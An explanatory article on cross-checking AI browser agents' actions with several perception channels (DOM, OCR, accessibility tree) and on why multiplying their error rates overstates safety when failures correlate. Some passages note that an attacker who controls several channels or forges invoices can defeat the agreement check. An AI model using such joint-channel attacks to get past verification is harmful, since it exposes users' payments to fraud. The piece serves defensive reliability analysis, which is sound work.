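# Multiplying error rates across independent perception channels, and how joint attacks defeat the product

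## Agents that act only when several sources of evidence agree

Some automated systems act on a fact only after several separate sources of evidence have confirmed it. Engineers have long designed nuclear protection systems and identity checks this way. Designers now apply the technique to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that click, type and pay on a user's behalf. It appeals to them largely because, if each source is seldom wrong, all of them should almost never be wrong together. They often estimate the chance of a joint error by multiplying the separate error rates. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the sources fail independently, and on whether somebody is trying to make them all fail at once.

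### An invoice and three ways to read it

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to pay a printing firm's invoice. The page shows a total of $480, but the agent's language model misreads it and proposes sending $4,800. This proposal is as well formed as the correct one, so an agent with no other check will send the money. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives a wrong invoice field as an example of an error that would only spoil a chatbot's answer but can trigger a real action when the model controls tools. In the paper's "evidence-carrying" agent, the model proposes the action and separate checkers must confirm the facts behind it.

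A source of evidence and the checker that reads it together make up a *channel*. The browser agent in the example has three.

One is the document object model, or DOM. The browser converts a web page's markup into a tree of objects that holds every element, attribute and piece of text, as MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree* describes. A checker that parses this tree can go to the element for the total and read the string "480.00" without having to recognize letter shapes. But it can't read text inside an image, such as a scanned invoice. *Mind the Web* (2025), a paper on the security of such agents, notes that an agent relying on the DOM alone may misunderstand a page whose content sits in images.

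Optical character recognition (OCR) finds letter shapes in a screenshot and returns text, so this channel works from roughly what a person would see. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for operating desktop software, lists several OCR weaknesses, including low-contrast text, unusual fonts, animations, overlapping windows and unsupported languages. If OCR misses a pale grey decimal point, it could read $480.00 as $48,000.

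Another channel is the accessibility tree, which exists for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. Each entry can have a name, a description, a role and a state, so the payment button might appear with the name "Pay now" and the role "button". Browsers build this tree from the DOM, so the two channels have a common origin even though their formats differ.

Web agents differ in which representations of a page they read. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts them into those that work mainly from screenshots, those that parse the DOM and those that use the accessibility tree. It puts WebSurfer, the browsing component of the Magentic-One system, in the last group. The developer Simon Willison highlighted OpenAI's advice, in its announcement of the Atlas browser, that site owners can help the agent by adding the same labels and roles that support screen readers. The web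 agent in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unsafe behaviour, receives the page's HTML, a screenshot and the accessibility tree together.

An agent can have all three channels without requiring them to agree. The app-testing agent in *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) starts with whichever channel has the best record on a given page, uses the others when confidence is low, and merges what they find. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that works from the accessibility tree and takes a screenshot when it needs something the tree lacks, such as a chart. In these designs, extra channels let the agent see more but protect it much less against false readings, because a single channel can still mislead it when it consults only that one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) comes closer to a real cross-check by having a second model compare the first model's reading of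 the screenshot with the DOM and flag mismatches, such as when a click would land on a transparent overlay.

### The agreement rule and the appeal of multiplying

Under the *agreement rule*, the agent acts only if every required channel confirms the fact. Before the agent pays the invoice, the DOM parser, the text reader and the accessibility checker must each find the proposed total. If any of them finds a different total or none at all, the agent does not pay.

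A channel can make two kinds of error. It can confirm something false, and the *per-channel error rate* is the probability of this over a stated set of cases, such as all the invoices for which the model has proposed a wrong total. The set must be stated because the rate depends on it. A text reader might pass one wrong total in a hundred on ordinary invoices and nearly every one on invoices that a fraudster designed to fool it. A channel can also fail to confirm something true. When that blocks a correct action, the result is a *false refusal*.

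The *joint failure rate* is the probability that all channels confirm the same falsehood in the same case. The agreement rule is meant to make this probability small. If the text reader wrongly reports $4,800 and the DOM parser wrongly reports $48, the payment stops because they disagree.

Now let each of the three channels err once in a hundred cases, and take a million invoices with a wrong proposed total. The DOM parser passes 10,000 of them. If the text reader errs on one in a hundred of those, 100 get past both. If the accessibility checker again errs on one in a hundred, a single wrong payment remains:

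0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

So three fairly ordinary checkers appear to be as reliable as a single checker that errs once in a million cases, which would be very hard to build. The *product bound* is the claim that the joint failure rate is at most this product. Zhang and colleagues state it as a proposition about their agent, assuming the channels err independently.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to laboratory safety. It calculates that if a worker overlooks 20% of hazards and an AI assistant overlooks 30%, both will overlook the same 6%. For a tired night-shift worker who overlooks half, the figure is 15%. These are projections from assumed miss rates, not counts of hazards that a real person and a real system both missed. Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation arises when the errors become correlated, as when people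 defer to a wrong AI output. Radpour also argues more broadly that a benchmark which grades the AI alone overlooks its value as a second layer. That argument doesn't depend on the 6% figure. It holds if the AI catches some hazards the worker would have missed and doesn't make the worker less careful.

### Chains and redundant checks

Multiplying error rates makes sense only for a parallel system, where harm requires every component to fail. In a series system, any single failure causes the harm. An operations-research textbook from McGraw Hill illustrates a series system with a car reduced to an engine and a transmission, which runs only if both work. Adding another fallible part weakens a series system, but adding one to a redundant check strengthens it or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

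The invoice agent's three channels form both a redundant check and a chain. They are redundant against wrong payments, since all three have to err before one goes through. But a correct payment has to pass every channel, so any one of them can hold it up.

Even when multiplying the channels' error rates is valid, the product gives the risk for only one fact. A payment depends on several, because a mistake in the total, the account number or the button is enough to make it wrong. If the joint failure rate for each of these facts really were one in a million, the rate for the payment could be as high as the sum of the three rates, or three in a million. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the risk of a whole action by a sum, with one term for each unsupported fact, one for the chance that the designers left a necessary fact off the list, and one for the chance that an action bypasses the check.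 Three channels that agree on the total don't protect against a wrong account number if nobody thought to require a check of it.

### What agreement costs

Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rates at which the three channels fail to confirm a correct payment. The payment goes through only if all three confirm it. If their refusals are independent, the probability of that is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃), and the false refusal rate is the remainder:

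1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

If three channels each wrongly reject 5% of correct payments, and their errors are independent, an agent that needs all three to agree blocks 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of correct payments. A fourth channel with the same error rate would raise this to about 19%.

Independence affects the total refusal rate less than it affects the joint failure rate. The total would be 5% if the three channels always refused the same payments, and 15% if they never refused the same ones. A designer who knows each channel's refusal rate can therefore estimate the share of payments the rule will refuse, even without knowing how the refusals overlap.

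However, an average of 5% can hide large differences between sites. *Tactile* reports that accessibility information can be missing, incorrect or stale, and that some controls have a role but no name. *Building Browser Agents* points out that anything a page draws on a canvas (an area that a script paints directly) may never reach the accessibility tree. If the printing firm's site draws its totals that way, the accessibility channel can't confirm them, and an agent that requires all three channels to agree will refuse every payment on that site.

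When some channels cannot detect a given fact, the obvious remedy is to require agreement only among the channels that can. This leaves fewer error rates to multiply. If each channel has an error rate of one in a hundred, going from three channels to two raises the calculated joint failure rate from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Zhang and colleagues adjust their own bound accordingly, and note that there is no corroboration when only one channel is left.

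When an agent refuses a payment, it can still ask the user to approve it. In a browser test by Zhang and colleagues, 30 of 35 harmless actions went ahead and the other five went to the user for confirmation. That 14% rate matches the formula only by coincidence. All five were page loads whose target domains the agent had not verified, and none came from a disagreement between channels, so the test doesn't show how often disagreement would block harmless actions. People who have to approve one payment in seven, nearly all of them correct, may well stop reading what they approve.

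### Earlier uses

Nuclear engineers faced these questions before browser agents existed. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The system's primary channel is software of about 100,000 lines, required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Either one can shut the reactor down. This is consistent with the agreement rule, even though a single channel can trigger the action, because the action is to stop. As with the invoice agent, any one channel can force the safe outcome, and the dangerous outcome requires all of them to fail.

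The drawback is also the same in industrial plants. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* states that wiring two shutdown controllers in this way makes a dangerous failure less likely but false shutdowns more frequent. Littlewood and Rushby say it would be wrong on the face of it to multiply the failure rates of two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands and claim one failure in a million.

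Self-driving cars often carry cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) because an obstacle that one sensor misses may still show up in another.

Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* illustrates the trade-off with two hypothetical, independent tests of identity. The weaker test wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users. The stronger test makes each error once in 1,000 tries. Daugman applies each test, and each combination of the two, to 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users.

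| Who gets in | Impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who passes the weaker test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Anyone who passes the stronger test | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Only those who pass both | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| Anyone who passes at least one | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |

Requiring both tests lets almost no impostors through but produces 5.5 times as many total errors as the stronger test alone. Whether this is worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The total weights all errors equally, but for a payment agent, one wrong transfer may well be worse than many needless questions.

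The extra refusals come from combining finished yes-or-no verdicts. NIST, the US standards institute, found that merging the match scores of two fingerprints, or of a fingerprint and a face, generally cut false rejections by 50 to 90% compared with the stronger input alone, with the same false acceptance rate. But when scores are merged, a very high score on one channel can offset a low score on another, which the agreement rule is meant to prevent.

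Daugman keeps the yes-or-no verdicts and makes the individual tests more lenient. In his iris-recognition system, a check that requires both eyes to match can tolerate mismatches in up to 38% of the bits that encode each iris. Fewer genuine users fail, and the calculated rate of false acceptance stays tiny because the two eyes' rates multiply. If instead the same impostors tended to pass with both eyes, the two-eye check could admit more of them than a stricter check of one eye.

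## When failure rates may be multiplied

The invoice calculation took the text reader's error rate over all the wrong totals, one in a hundred, and applied it to the 10,000 that get past the DOM parser. Those 10,000 are a selected group, and the text reader may do much worse on them. The calculation should use the *conditional error rate*, the probability that one channel fails when another has failed. Multiplying the ordinary error rates gives the right answer only if the text reader's conditional error rate equals its ordinary one.

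### Where the product comes from

Write F₁, F₂ and F₃ for the events that the DOM parser, the text reader and the accessibility checker confirm a wrong total, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for their error rates. With a vertical bar for "given that", the joint failure rate is always

P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂)

This assumes nothing about the channels. It takes the share of wrong totals that pass the first channel, then the share of those that pass the second, then the share of those that pass the third.

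Suppose the channels are *mutually independent*, meaning that knowing which of the others failed never changes the probability that any given channel fails. The conditional rates then equal the ordinary ones, and the joint failure rate is exactly p₁ × p₂ × p₃. If the designer knows only upper limits for the three rates, the product of those limits is an upper bound on the joint failure rate.

The derivation does not depend on who built the channels or what format they read. Two checkers from different companies, with no code in common, can still make errors on the same invoices.

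### The covariance term

For two channels, a single number accounts for the whole difference between the joint failure rate and the product. Score each channel 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't. The covariance of the two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the scores multiply to 1 only when both channels fail, the average of their product is the joint failure rate, and so

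joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(F₁, F₂)

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives this identity for two particular programs. It holds whatever causes the covariance.

Covariances are hard to judge by eye, so statisticians often convert them to a correlation φ, which is 0 when the two failures are independent and 1 when the channels always fail together:

Cov(F₁, F₂) = φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

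If both channels err in 1% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00495. The joint failure rate is then 0.0001 + 0.00495, or about 0.5%, which is about fifty times the product of the two error rates.

| Correlation between two 1% channels | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the product | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1 | 1% |
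| 0.01 | 0.020% | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 11 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100% |

If two channels each err once in a hundred cases, even a correlation of 0.01 between their errors makes the joint failure rate about twice the product of their error rates. The increase is larger for more accurate channels. If each errs once in a thousand cases, the same correlation makes the joint rate about eleven times the product. Much higher correlations do occur. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between two copies of one language model working on the same tasks.

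### Chains and redundant pairs

Engineers also multiply when they estimate the reliability of a chain. Suppose one program extracts the invoice total and another types it into the payment form, so that both must work. Replacing each failure score with a success score reverses the sign of both variables, which leaves their covariance unchanged:

P(both work) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov(F₁, F₂)

Positive covariance therefore makes it more likely that both work and more likely that both fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this makes the product too pessimistic for a chain of two, which works only if both work, and too optimistic for a redundant pair, which fails only if both fail.

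The two errors are equal in absolute size but very different in proportion. For two components that each fail 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, multiplying gives a 1.99% failure rate for the chain, when the true rate is about 1.5%. That estimate is a third too high, which is usually tolerable. For the redundant pair, multiplying gives 0.01%, when the true rate is about 0.5%, or 50 times higher. An engineer who has mostly worked with chains may think of multiplying as cautious, but for a redundant check it underestimates the risk.

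### Independent pairs are not enough

With three channels, checking that each pair is independent isn't enough to justify multiplying all three failure rates. In a standard counterexample from probability theory, channels 1 and 2 each fail half the time, independently of each other, and channel 3 fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work. This gives four equally likely cases.

| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
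|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails |
| fails | works | works |
| works | fails | works |
| works | works | fails |

Every pair of channels is independent. Channels 1 and 3, for example, fail together only in the top row, which is 1/4 of cases and equals the product of their failure rates, 1/2 × 1/2. A tester who compared the channels two at a time would find no dependence. Yet all three fail together in 1/4 of cases, while the product of their three rates is 1/8. The outcomes of any two channels determine the outcome of the third.

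There is also no row in which all three work, though multiplication predicts a probability of 1/8 for that too. So in this example the product is too optimistic for both a chain and a redundant check. The rule that dependence makes the product err in opposite directions for these two designs is reliable only with two components.

The problem is worse at realistic error rates than at one half. Suppose three channels each have a 1% error rate and there are again a million wrong totals. Each channel passes 10,000 of them. If every pair of channels is independent, each pair has 100 of these in common. Those could be the same 100 for every pair, in which case the third channel stops none of the wrong totals that the first two pass, and all three pass 100 rather than one. Pairwise independence guarantees only that the joint failure rate is no higher than the product of the two smallest error rates.

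Zhang and colleagues state the product bound for their agent "under pairwise independence". The bound is correct for two channels, where pairwise and mutual independence are the same condition, but for three the proposition as worded is false because it needs mutual independence. The wording is easy to correct, but mutual independence is harder to show, since testing the channels two at a time can't establish it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the bound becomes optimistic when an attacker controls both the DOM and the screenshot. They also exclude an adversary who jointly controls the DOM, the rendered pixels, the accessibility tree and the browser's record of where the page came from. They advise hardening each channel and not relying on independence alone.

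Pairwise figures also don't determine how often all the channels fail together when the channels are known to be dependent. In an example by Bhardwaj and colleagues, three components each work 60% of the time, and both components in any pair work 46.5% of the time. They give two probability distributions that match these figures. All three components fail in about 20% of cases under one and about 27% under the other.

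### Why separately built channels fail together

The classic explanation of joint failure comes from research on software for jobs such as flight control. To guard against programming errors, engineers had several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and let the majority of the programs decide each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that even when the teams have no contact, their programs need not fail independently, as many had hoped they would.

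Their model starts from a function θ(x), which gives the proportion of all the programs that programmers might have written that fail on the input x. Later authors call it the difficulty of the input. Draw two programs at random from this population. On any one input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², so for a single known input multiplication is correct. But the system has to deal with a whole range of inputs, and its joint failure rate is the average of θ² over that range:

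average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is what a designer would get by multiplying the two error rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, independently written programs fail together more often than the product implies. Eckhardt and Lee thought constant difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

Two coins that don't affect each other can still have correlated outcomes if they share a condition. Suppose two conditions are equally likely, and each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one and 0.6 under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 that multiplying their overall rates would give.

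The effect can be far larger for channels that are rarely wrong. Suppose 99% of invoices are easy, and each channel errs on one in a thousand of them. The other 1% are hard, perhaps because they show two amounts labelled "Total", one before a credit and one after it, and each channel errs on half of those. Suppose too that the errors are independent within each group. A channel's overall error rate is

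0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

or about 0.6%. Squaring this gives a predicted joint failure rate of about 0.000036 for two channels. The real rate is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

which is some seventy times higher. When the DOM parser errs, the invoice is probably a hard one (the chance is 83%), so the probability that the text reader errs as well goes up from 0.6% to 42%.

A third channel of the same kind would only halve the joint failure rate, although multiplying the error rates gives a reduction by a factor of about 167. Nearly all the failures that remain with two channels are on hard invoices, where each channel is wrong half the time. Even eliminating every error on easy invoices would hardly help, because the joint failure rate for two channels would still be 0.0025.

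A designer who can recognize the hard invoices can estimate the joint failure rate better by multiplying the channels' error rates within each group and then averaging the results, as in the second calculation. This is correct only if, within each group, difficulty doesn't vary and nothing else makes the channels err together.

Hard cases can spoil the estimate even when they are less hard than this. In one illustration, Eckhardt and Lee assume that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A designer who assumes independence would calculate that a majority vote needs five programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, but in the model it needs seventeen. They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable if there are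 inputs that most programs get wrong. The agreement rule avoids that particular problem, since every channel has to err before a wrong payment goes through.

Hughes arrived at a similar model for hardware in 1987, apparently independently. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains it with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps and needs only one of them to start. If one pump fails, the conditions, which include things like the maintenance policy, are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose each pump fails 10% of the time on average. If the chance is 10% under all conditions, both fail 1% of the time. If instead every pump of that type fails under a tenth of conditions and none fails under the rest, both fail 10% of the time, and the second pump adds no protection. Fog could similarly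 make a car's camera and its lidar both more likely to fail.

The model's results are averages over all the programs that might have been written, which seriously limits their use in assessing a particular system. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up population of four programs and five inputs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, and two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability 0.0037, whereas multiplying their individual failure probabilities gives 0.0000336. But two of the programs fail on exactly the same inputs and so fail together with probability 0.0085, while some other pairs never fail together. The difficulty function is also nearly impossible to measure in practice, because that would take many separately written programs for the same job. The model therefore gives a designer good reason to expect positive covariance, but no way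 to calculate how much a given agent has.

### Channels with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every program comes from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is hard for all. That is a poor description of a text reader and a DOM parser. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams deliberately develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

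joint failure rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two channels fail together less often than the product predicts.

Suppose two channels each err on 1% of invoices overall, so the product of their error rates is 0.0001. Channel A errs on 1.9% of one half of the invoices and 0.1% of the other half, and channel B has these rates reversed. The joint failure rate is then 0.019 × 0.001, or 0.000019, about a fifth of the product. If both channels had the higher error rate on the same half, the joint failure rate would be 0.000181, nearly twice the product.

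Something like this could happen with the invoice agent. The text reader may miss a pale decimal point that the DOM parser reads correctly. If a script has moved an old total off the edge of the screen, the total is still in the DOM, and the parser may return it as the current one, but it won't appear in the text reader's input. The accessibility checker is less useful for catching this parser error, since its tree comes from the same DOM and may well contain the old total too.

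Building the two channels by different methods has an advantage even if the covariance stays positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, θ_A × θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². So the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is no higher than the average of the rates for a pair built by method A and a pair built by method B. Littlewood and colleagues therefore regard Eckhardt and Lee's model as the most pessimistic case of the broader model. The result applies when the system fails only if every channel errs, as under the agreement rule. For systems that need two votes out of three, Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple result.

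A channel's reliability matters as well as its difference from the others. Littlewood and colleagues note that if method B is much less reliable than method A, a pair with one program built by each method can be worse than two programs built by method A. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

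The harder problem is showing that the covariance is zero or negative. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation from one experiment, but they call the case contrived, and calculating it took dozens of programs that no ordinary project would have. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming even independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it as an axiom.

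*Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a system with one software channel and one hardware channel. The bound requires engineers to know how difficulty varies for the hardware, but for the software they need only the average failure rate.

### A product that doesn't need independent failures

In one case, multiplying two probabilities is justified even though the channels may not fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument for systems like the one at Sizewell B, where one channel is complex and the other very simple. Engineers cannot plausibly claim that the complex channel, A, has no faults, so they estimate how often it fails. The simple channel, B, might have no faults, so they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation.

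If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst and suppose that it fails whenever A does. The system's failure rate is then at most

P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in a thousand emergencies and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000.

Hard cases don't undermine this product. A's failure is evidence that the current emergency is difficult, so B may also be more likely to fail in it. But whether B has a flaw was settled when its engineers finished it, and doesn't depend on what kind of emergency comes along today.

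The argument assumes that both probabilities are known, but in practice assessors are unsure of them, and the errors in their two estimates can be dependent. For example, if both teams worked from the same mistaken list of hazards, both probabilities may be higher than the assessors think, and multiplying the two best guesses would give too low a figure. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider quite plausible, assessors can still calculate a cautious bound from just three estimated numbers.

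A text reader is far too error-prone to be the simple channel in such an argument. A better candidate would be a check that compares the payee's account number, character by character, with a list the user keeps outside the web page, though it could verify only the account, not the total.

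## Limits on joint failure that do not assume independence

A designer who can't show that the channels fail independently can still set an upper bound on the joint failure rate. The bound depends on what the designer has measured. If that is only each channel's error rate, the bound is far above the product of those rates.

### What the separate error rates guarantee

If the designer knows the error rates of m channels and nothing else, the joint failure rate must lie within these limits:

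max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₘ

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. The upper limit is the error rate of the most accurate channel, because a wrong total that gets past every channel must get past that one. For the lower limit, each channel with error rate p stops a share 1 − p of the wrong totals. Together, the channels can stop at most the sum of those shares, so at least the remainder gets through.

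Three channels that each err once in a hundred cases therefore guarantee a joint failure rate of at most 1%, not one in a million. Out of a million wrong totals, between 0 and 10,000 could get past all three.

Both ends of the range can occur. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for several components all succeeding, and the same argument works for failures. The joint failure rate is 1% if all three channels err on the same 10,000 of the million wrong totals, and zero if each errs on a separate 10,000. Testing the channels one at a time gives the same three error rates in both cases, so no formula can narrow the range from those rates alone.

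Adding further 1% channels leaves the ceiling at 1%. The extra channels may well help, but their error rates alone can't prove it.

The lower limit on joint failure is zero for accurate channels but can be high for inaccurate ones. If a fraudster designs invoices that fool each of the three channels 90% of the time, at least 70% of the invoices must fool all three, since 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

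### What measuring the overlap adds

The chain rule from the previous section multiplies one channel's error rate by the conditional error rates of the others. A designer who hasn't measured a conditional rate has to count it as 1, so each further measurement can lower the ceiling on joint failure. Suppose the DOM parser passes 1% of wrong totals and, in a test, the text reader passes 20% of those. The ceiling falls from 1% to 0.2%, even with no data on the accessibility checker. If the accessibility checker passes half of the totals that got past the other two, the joint failure rate is 0.1%. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because each conditional rate is measured only on totals that got past the earlier channels.

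Testing the channels in pairs can lower the upper limit on how often they all fail together, but it doesn't establish the actual rate. Suppose three channels each fail in 10% of cases, and any two of them fail together in 3%. All three can't fail together more often than two of them do, so the limit drops from 10% to 3%. These measurements are consistent with all three never failing together, and also with all three failing whenever any two do.

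| Channels that fail | Lowest joint failure rate | Highest joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0% | 3% |
| Exactly two (for each of the three pairs) | 3% | 0% |
| Exactly one (for each of the three channels) | 4% | 7% |
| None | 79% | 76% |

The product of the three error rates is 0.1%, a thirtieth of the ceiling. Each channel has an error rate of 30% when one other has failed, but the rate can be higher when both others have failed. In the right-hand column it is 100%, so calculating 10% × 30% × 30% = 0.9% would understate how often all three fail together.

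Sometimes engineers know how bad a channel can get even though they haven't tested it together with the others. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* uses such knowledge about a hardware channel that backs up software. In a simple version, the software fails once in a thousand demands, and the hardware fails at most 5% of the time under the worst conditions. If the two fail independently under any given conditions, the joint failure rate is at most 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000, even if all the software's failures occur where the hardware is weakest. A comparable limit for a text reader would have to hold on the hardest invoice it could receive, and the reader may well fail on that invoice every time.

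### Finding the worst case by linear programming

The worst case is easy to find by hand for three channels, but more channels or sampling error in the measurements require a computer. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a linear programme, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum whose terms must satisfy linear equations or inequalities. They are mainly interested in chains of AI agents where every stage has to succeed, so they look for the lowest probability of all stages succeeding that is consistent with the data.

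The unknowns are the probabilities of the separate outcomes, or cells. Each stage either succeeds or fails, so three stages have eight cells and four have sixteen. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Each measurement then restricts the cell probabilities. The probabilities of the cells in which stage 1 succeeds must add up to stage 1's success rate, and those of the cells in which stages 1 and 2 both succeed must add up to the rate at which both succeed. Statisticians call these rates moments. Four stages have four single rates, six pair rates and four three-way rates.

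Because the rates are estimated from a limited sample, the programme allows each one a range instead of fixing its value. Each range is a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval based on the exact binomial distribution, and together the intervals form a box. To be at least 95% sure that the box contains all the true rates, the method divides the 5% risk of error among the measurements. With ten measurements, each interval is allowed a 0.5% chance of missing its true rate.

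Finally, the computer searches every set of cell probabilities that fits inside the box for the one with the lowest chance that all stages succeed. If the box contains the true rates, the real system is among the candidates, so its success rate can't be lower than this minimum, however the stages' failures are related. When the rates are known exactly, some candidate reaches the minimum, so the same measurements can't justify a higher floor.

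Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to 717 tasks that four copies of one language model each attempted. All four succeeded on 53.28% of the tasks. Using only the rates for single copies and pairs, they certified that all four succeed with probability at least 0.2455. Adding the three-way rates raised this floor to 0.4116. If the measured rates were exact, the floor would be 0.5272, so most of the gap between 0.4116 and the observed 0.5328 comes from sampling error, which a larger test would reduce.

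Adding more kinds of measurement doesn't always raise the floor, because each new one leaves less of the 5% risk for the others, which widens their intervals. A tester can avoid this by dividing the risk in advance among all the measurements they might use. In this case, that would have lowered the ten-measurement floor from 0.2455 to 0.2357.

### From a success floor to a joint-failure ceiling

If all four copies succeed together on at least 41.16% of tasks, then at most 58.84% of tasks have at least one failure. Those tasks include every joint failure, so the joint failure rate is also at most 58.84%. The single and pair rates alone would give an upper limit of 75.45%.

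The 58.84% ceiling is loose. In the test, at least one copy failed on 46.72% of tasks, so no single copy can have failed on more than that. Even allowing for sampling error, the Fréchet–Hoeffding ceiling would be lower than 58.84%. The designer of a redundant check should instead have the programme maximise the probability that every channel fails.

With exactly three channels, the two problems are equivalent. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the rates at which the channels succeed, and s₁₂, s₁₃ and s₂₃ the rates at which pairs of them do, then

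P(all fail) = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) + (s₁₂ + s₁₃ + s₂₃) − P(all succeed)

With three channels, once the single and pair rates are known, raising the floor for all three working by one percentage point lowers the ceiling for all three failing by the same amount. In the earlier table, the 76% floor for all three working corresponds to the 3% ceiling for all three failing. With four channels, the last term in the inclusion-exclusion formula has a plus sign, so the ceiling on joint failure corresponds to the ceiling on success, and a success floor of 0.4116 doesn't determine it.

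A designer who can run every channel on the same cases may not need the programme. Counting how often all four copies succeeded on the 717 tasks gives a 95% lower limit of about 0.50, which is better than 0.4116. Bhardwaj and colleagues include direct counting as an option and intend the programme for systems that nobody has run from end to end. The programme could help if, for example, one team had tested the DOM parser with the text reader and another had tested the text reader with the accessibility checker.

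It also works only for a fairly small number of channels, because each added channel doubles the number of cells. It can handle three or four channels, but not a chain of fifty stages.

The more serious restriction is that the test tasks must be independent draws from the same population as the tasks the system will face. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for dependence between successive tasks and found little. Even when they assumed more dependence than they had found, the floor fell by at most 2.69 percentage points. But a fraudster who chooses the invoices changes the population, so pair rates measured on ordinary invoices give no upper bound on the rates for forged ones.

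### Why a fitted model can get worse with more data

A worst-case limit may seem needlessly pessimistic, so a statistician may instead estimate how the failures are related, commonly with a one-factor Gaussian copula. This model gives each channel a hidden score that combines a factor shared by all the channels with the channel's own noise, and a channel fails when its score falls below a threshold. The statistician sets the thresholds from the single failure rates, and the weight of the shared factor from the rates at which pairs of channels fail together. The fitted model then gives a probability that all the channels fail together, even if nobody has measured it.

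That probability can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, three components each work 60% of the time and any two both work 46.5% of the time. The Gaussian model gives a probability of 0.3921 that all three work. Bhardwaj and colleagues use their linear programme to find another distribution with the same single and pair rates, in which the probability is only 0.3305, a difference of 0.0617. By the formula for three channels, the probability of joint failure is higher by the same amount. In this distribution, whenever two components fail, the third fails too, so the third channel of a redundant check adds no protection once the other two have failed.

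Suppose this distribution is the true one, and an analyst uses the Gaussian model to report a 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate. The analyst sets the limit below the model's estimate by a margin for sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of tasks n grows. The gap of 0.0617 does not shrink, because it comes from the wrong choice of model. The margin may cover the gap when there are few tasks, but with many tasks the reported limit ends up above the true success rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, whenever a fitted model overestimates success in this way, the chance that the limit is correct tends to zero as n grows.

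They also simulated the example 200 times at each of four sample sizes. The limit was correct in 36% of the runs with 250 tasks, 7% with 500, 3% with 1,000 and 1% with 2,000. When the data did come from the Gaussian model, the limit was correct in 94 to 96% of runs at every size. The floor from the linear programme was correct every time.

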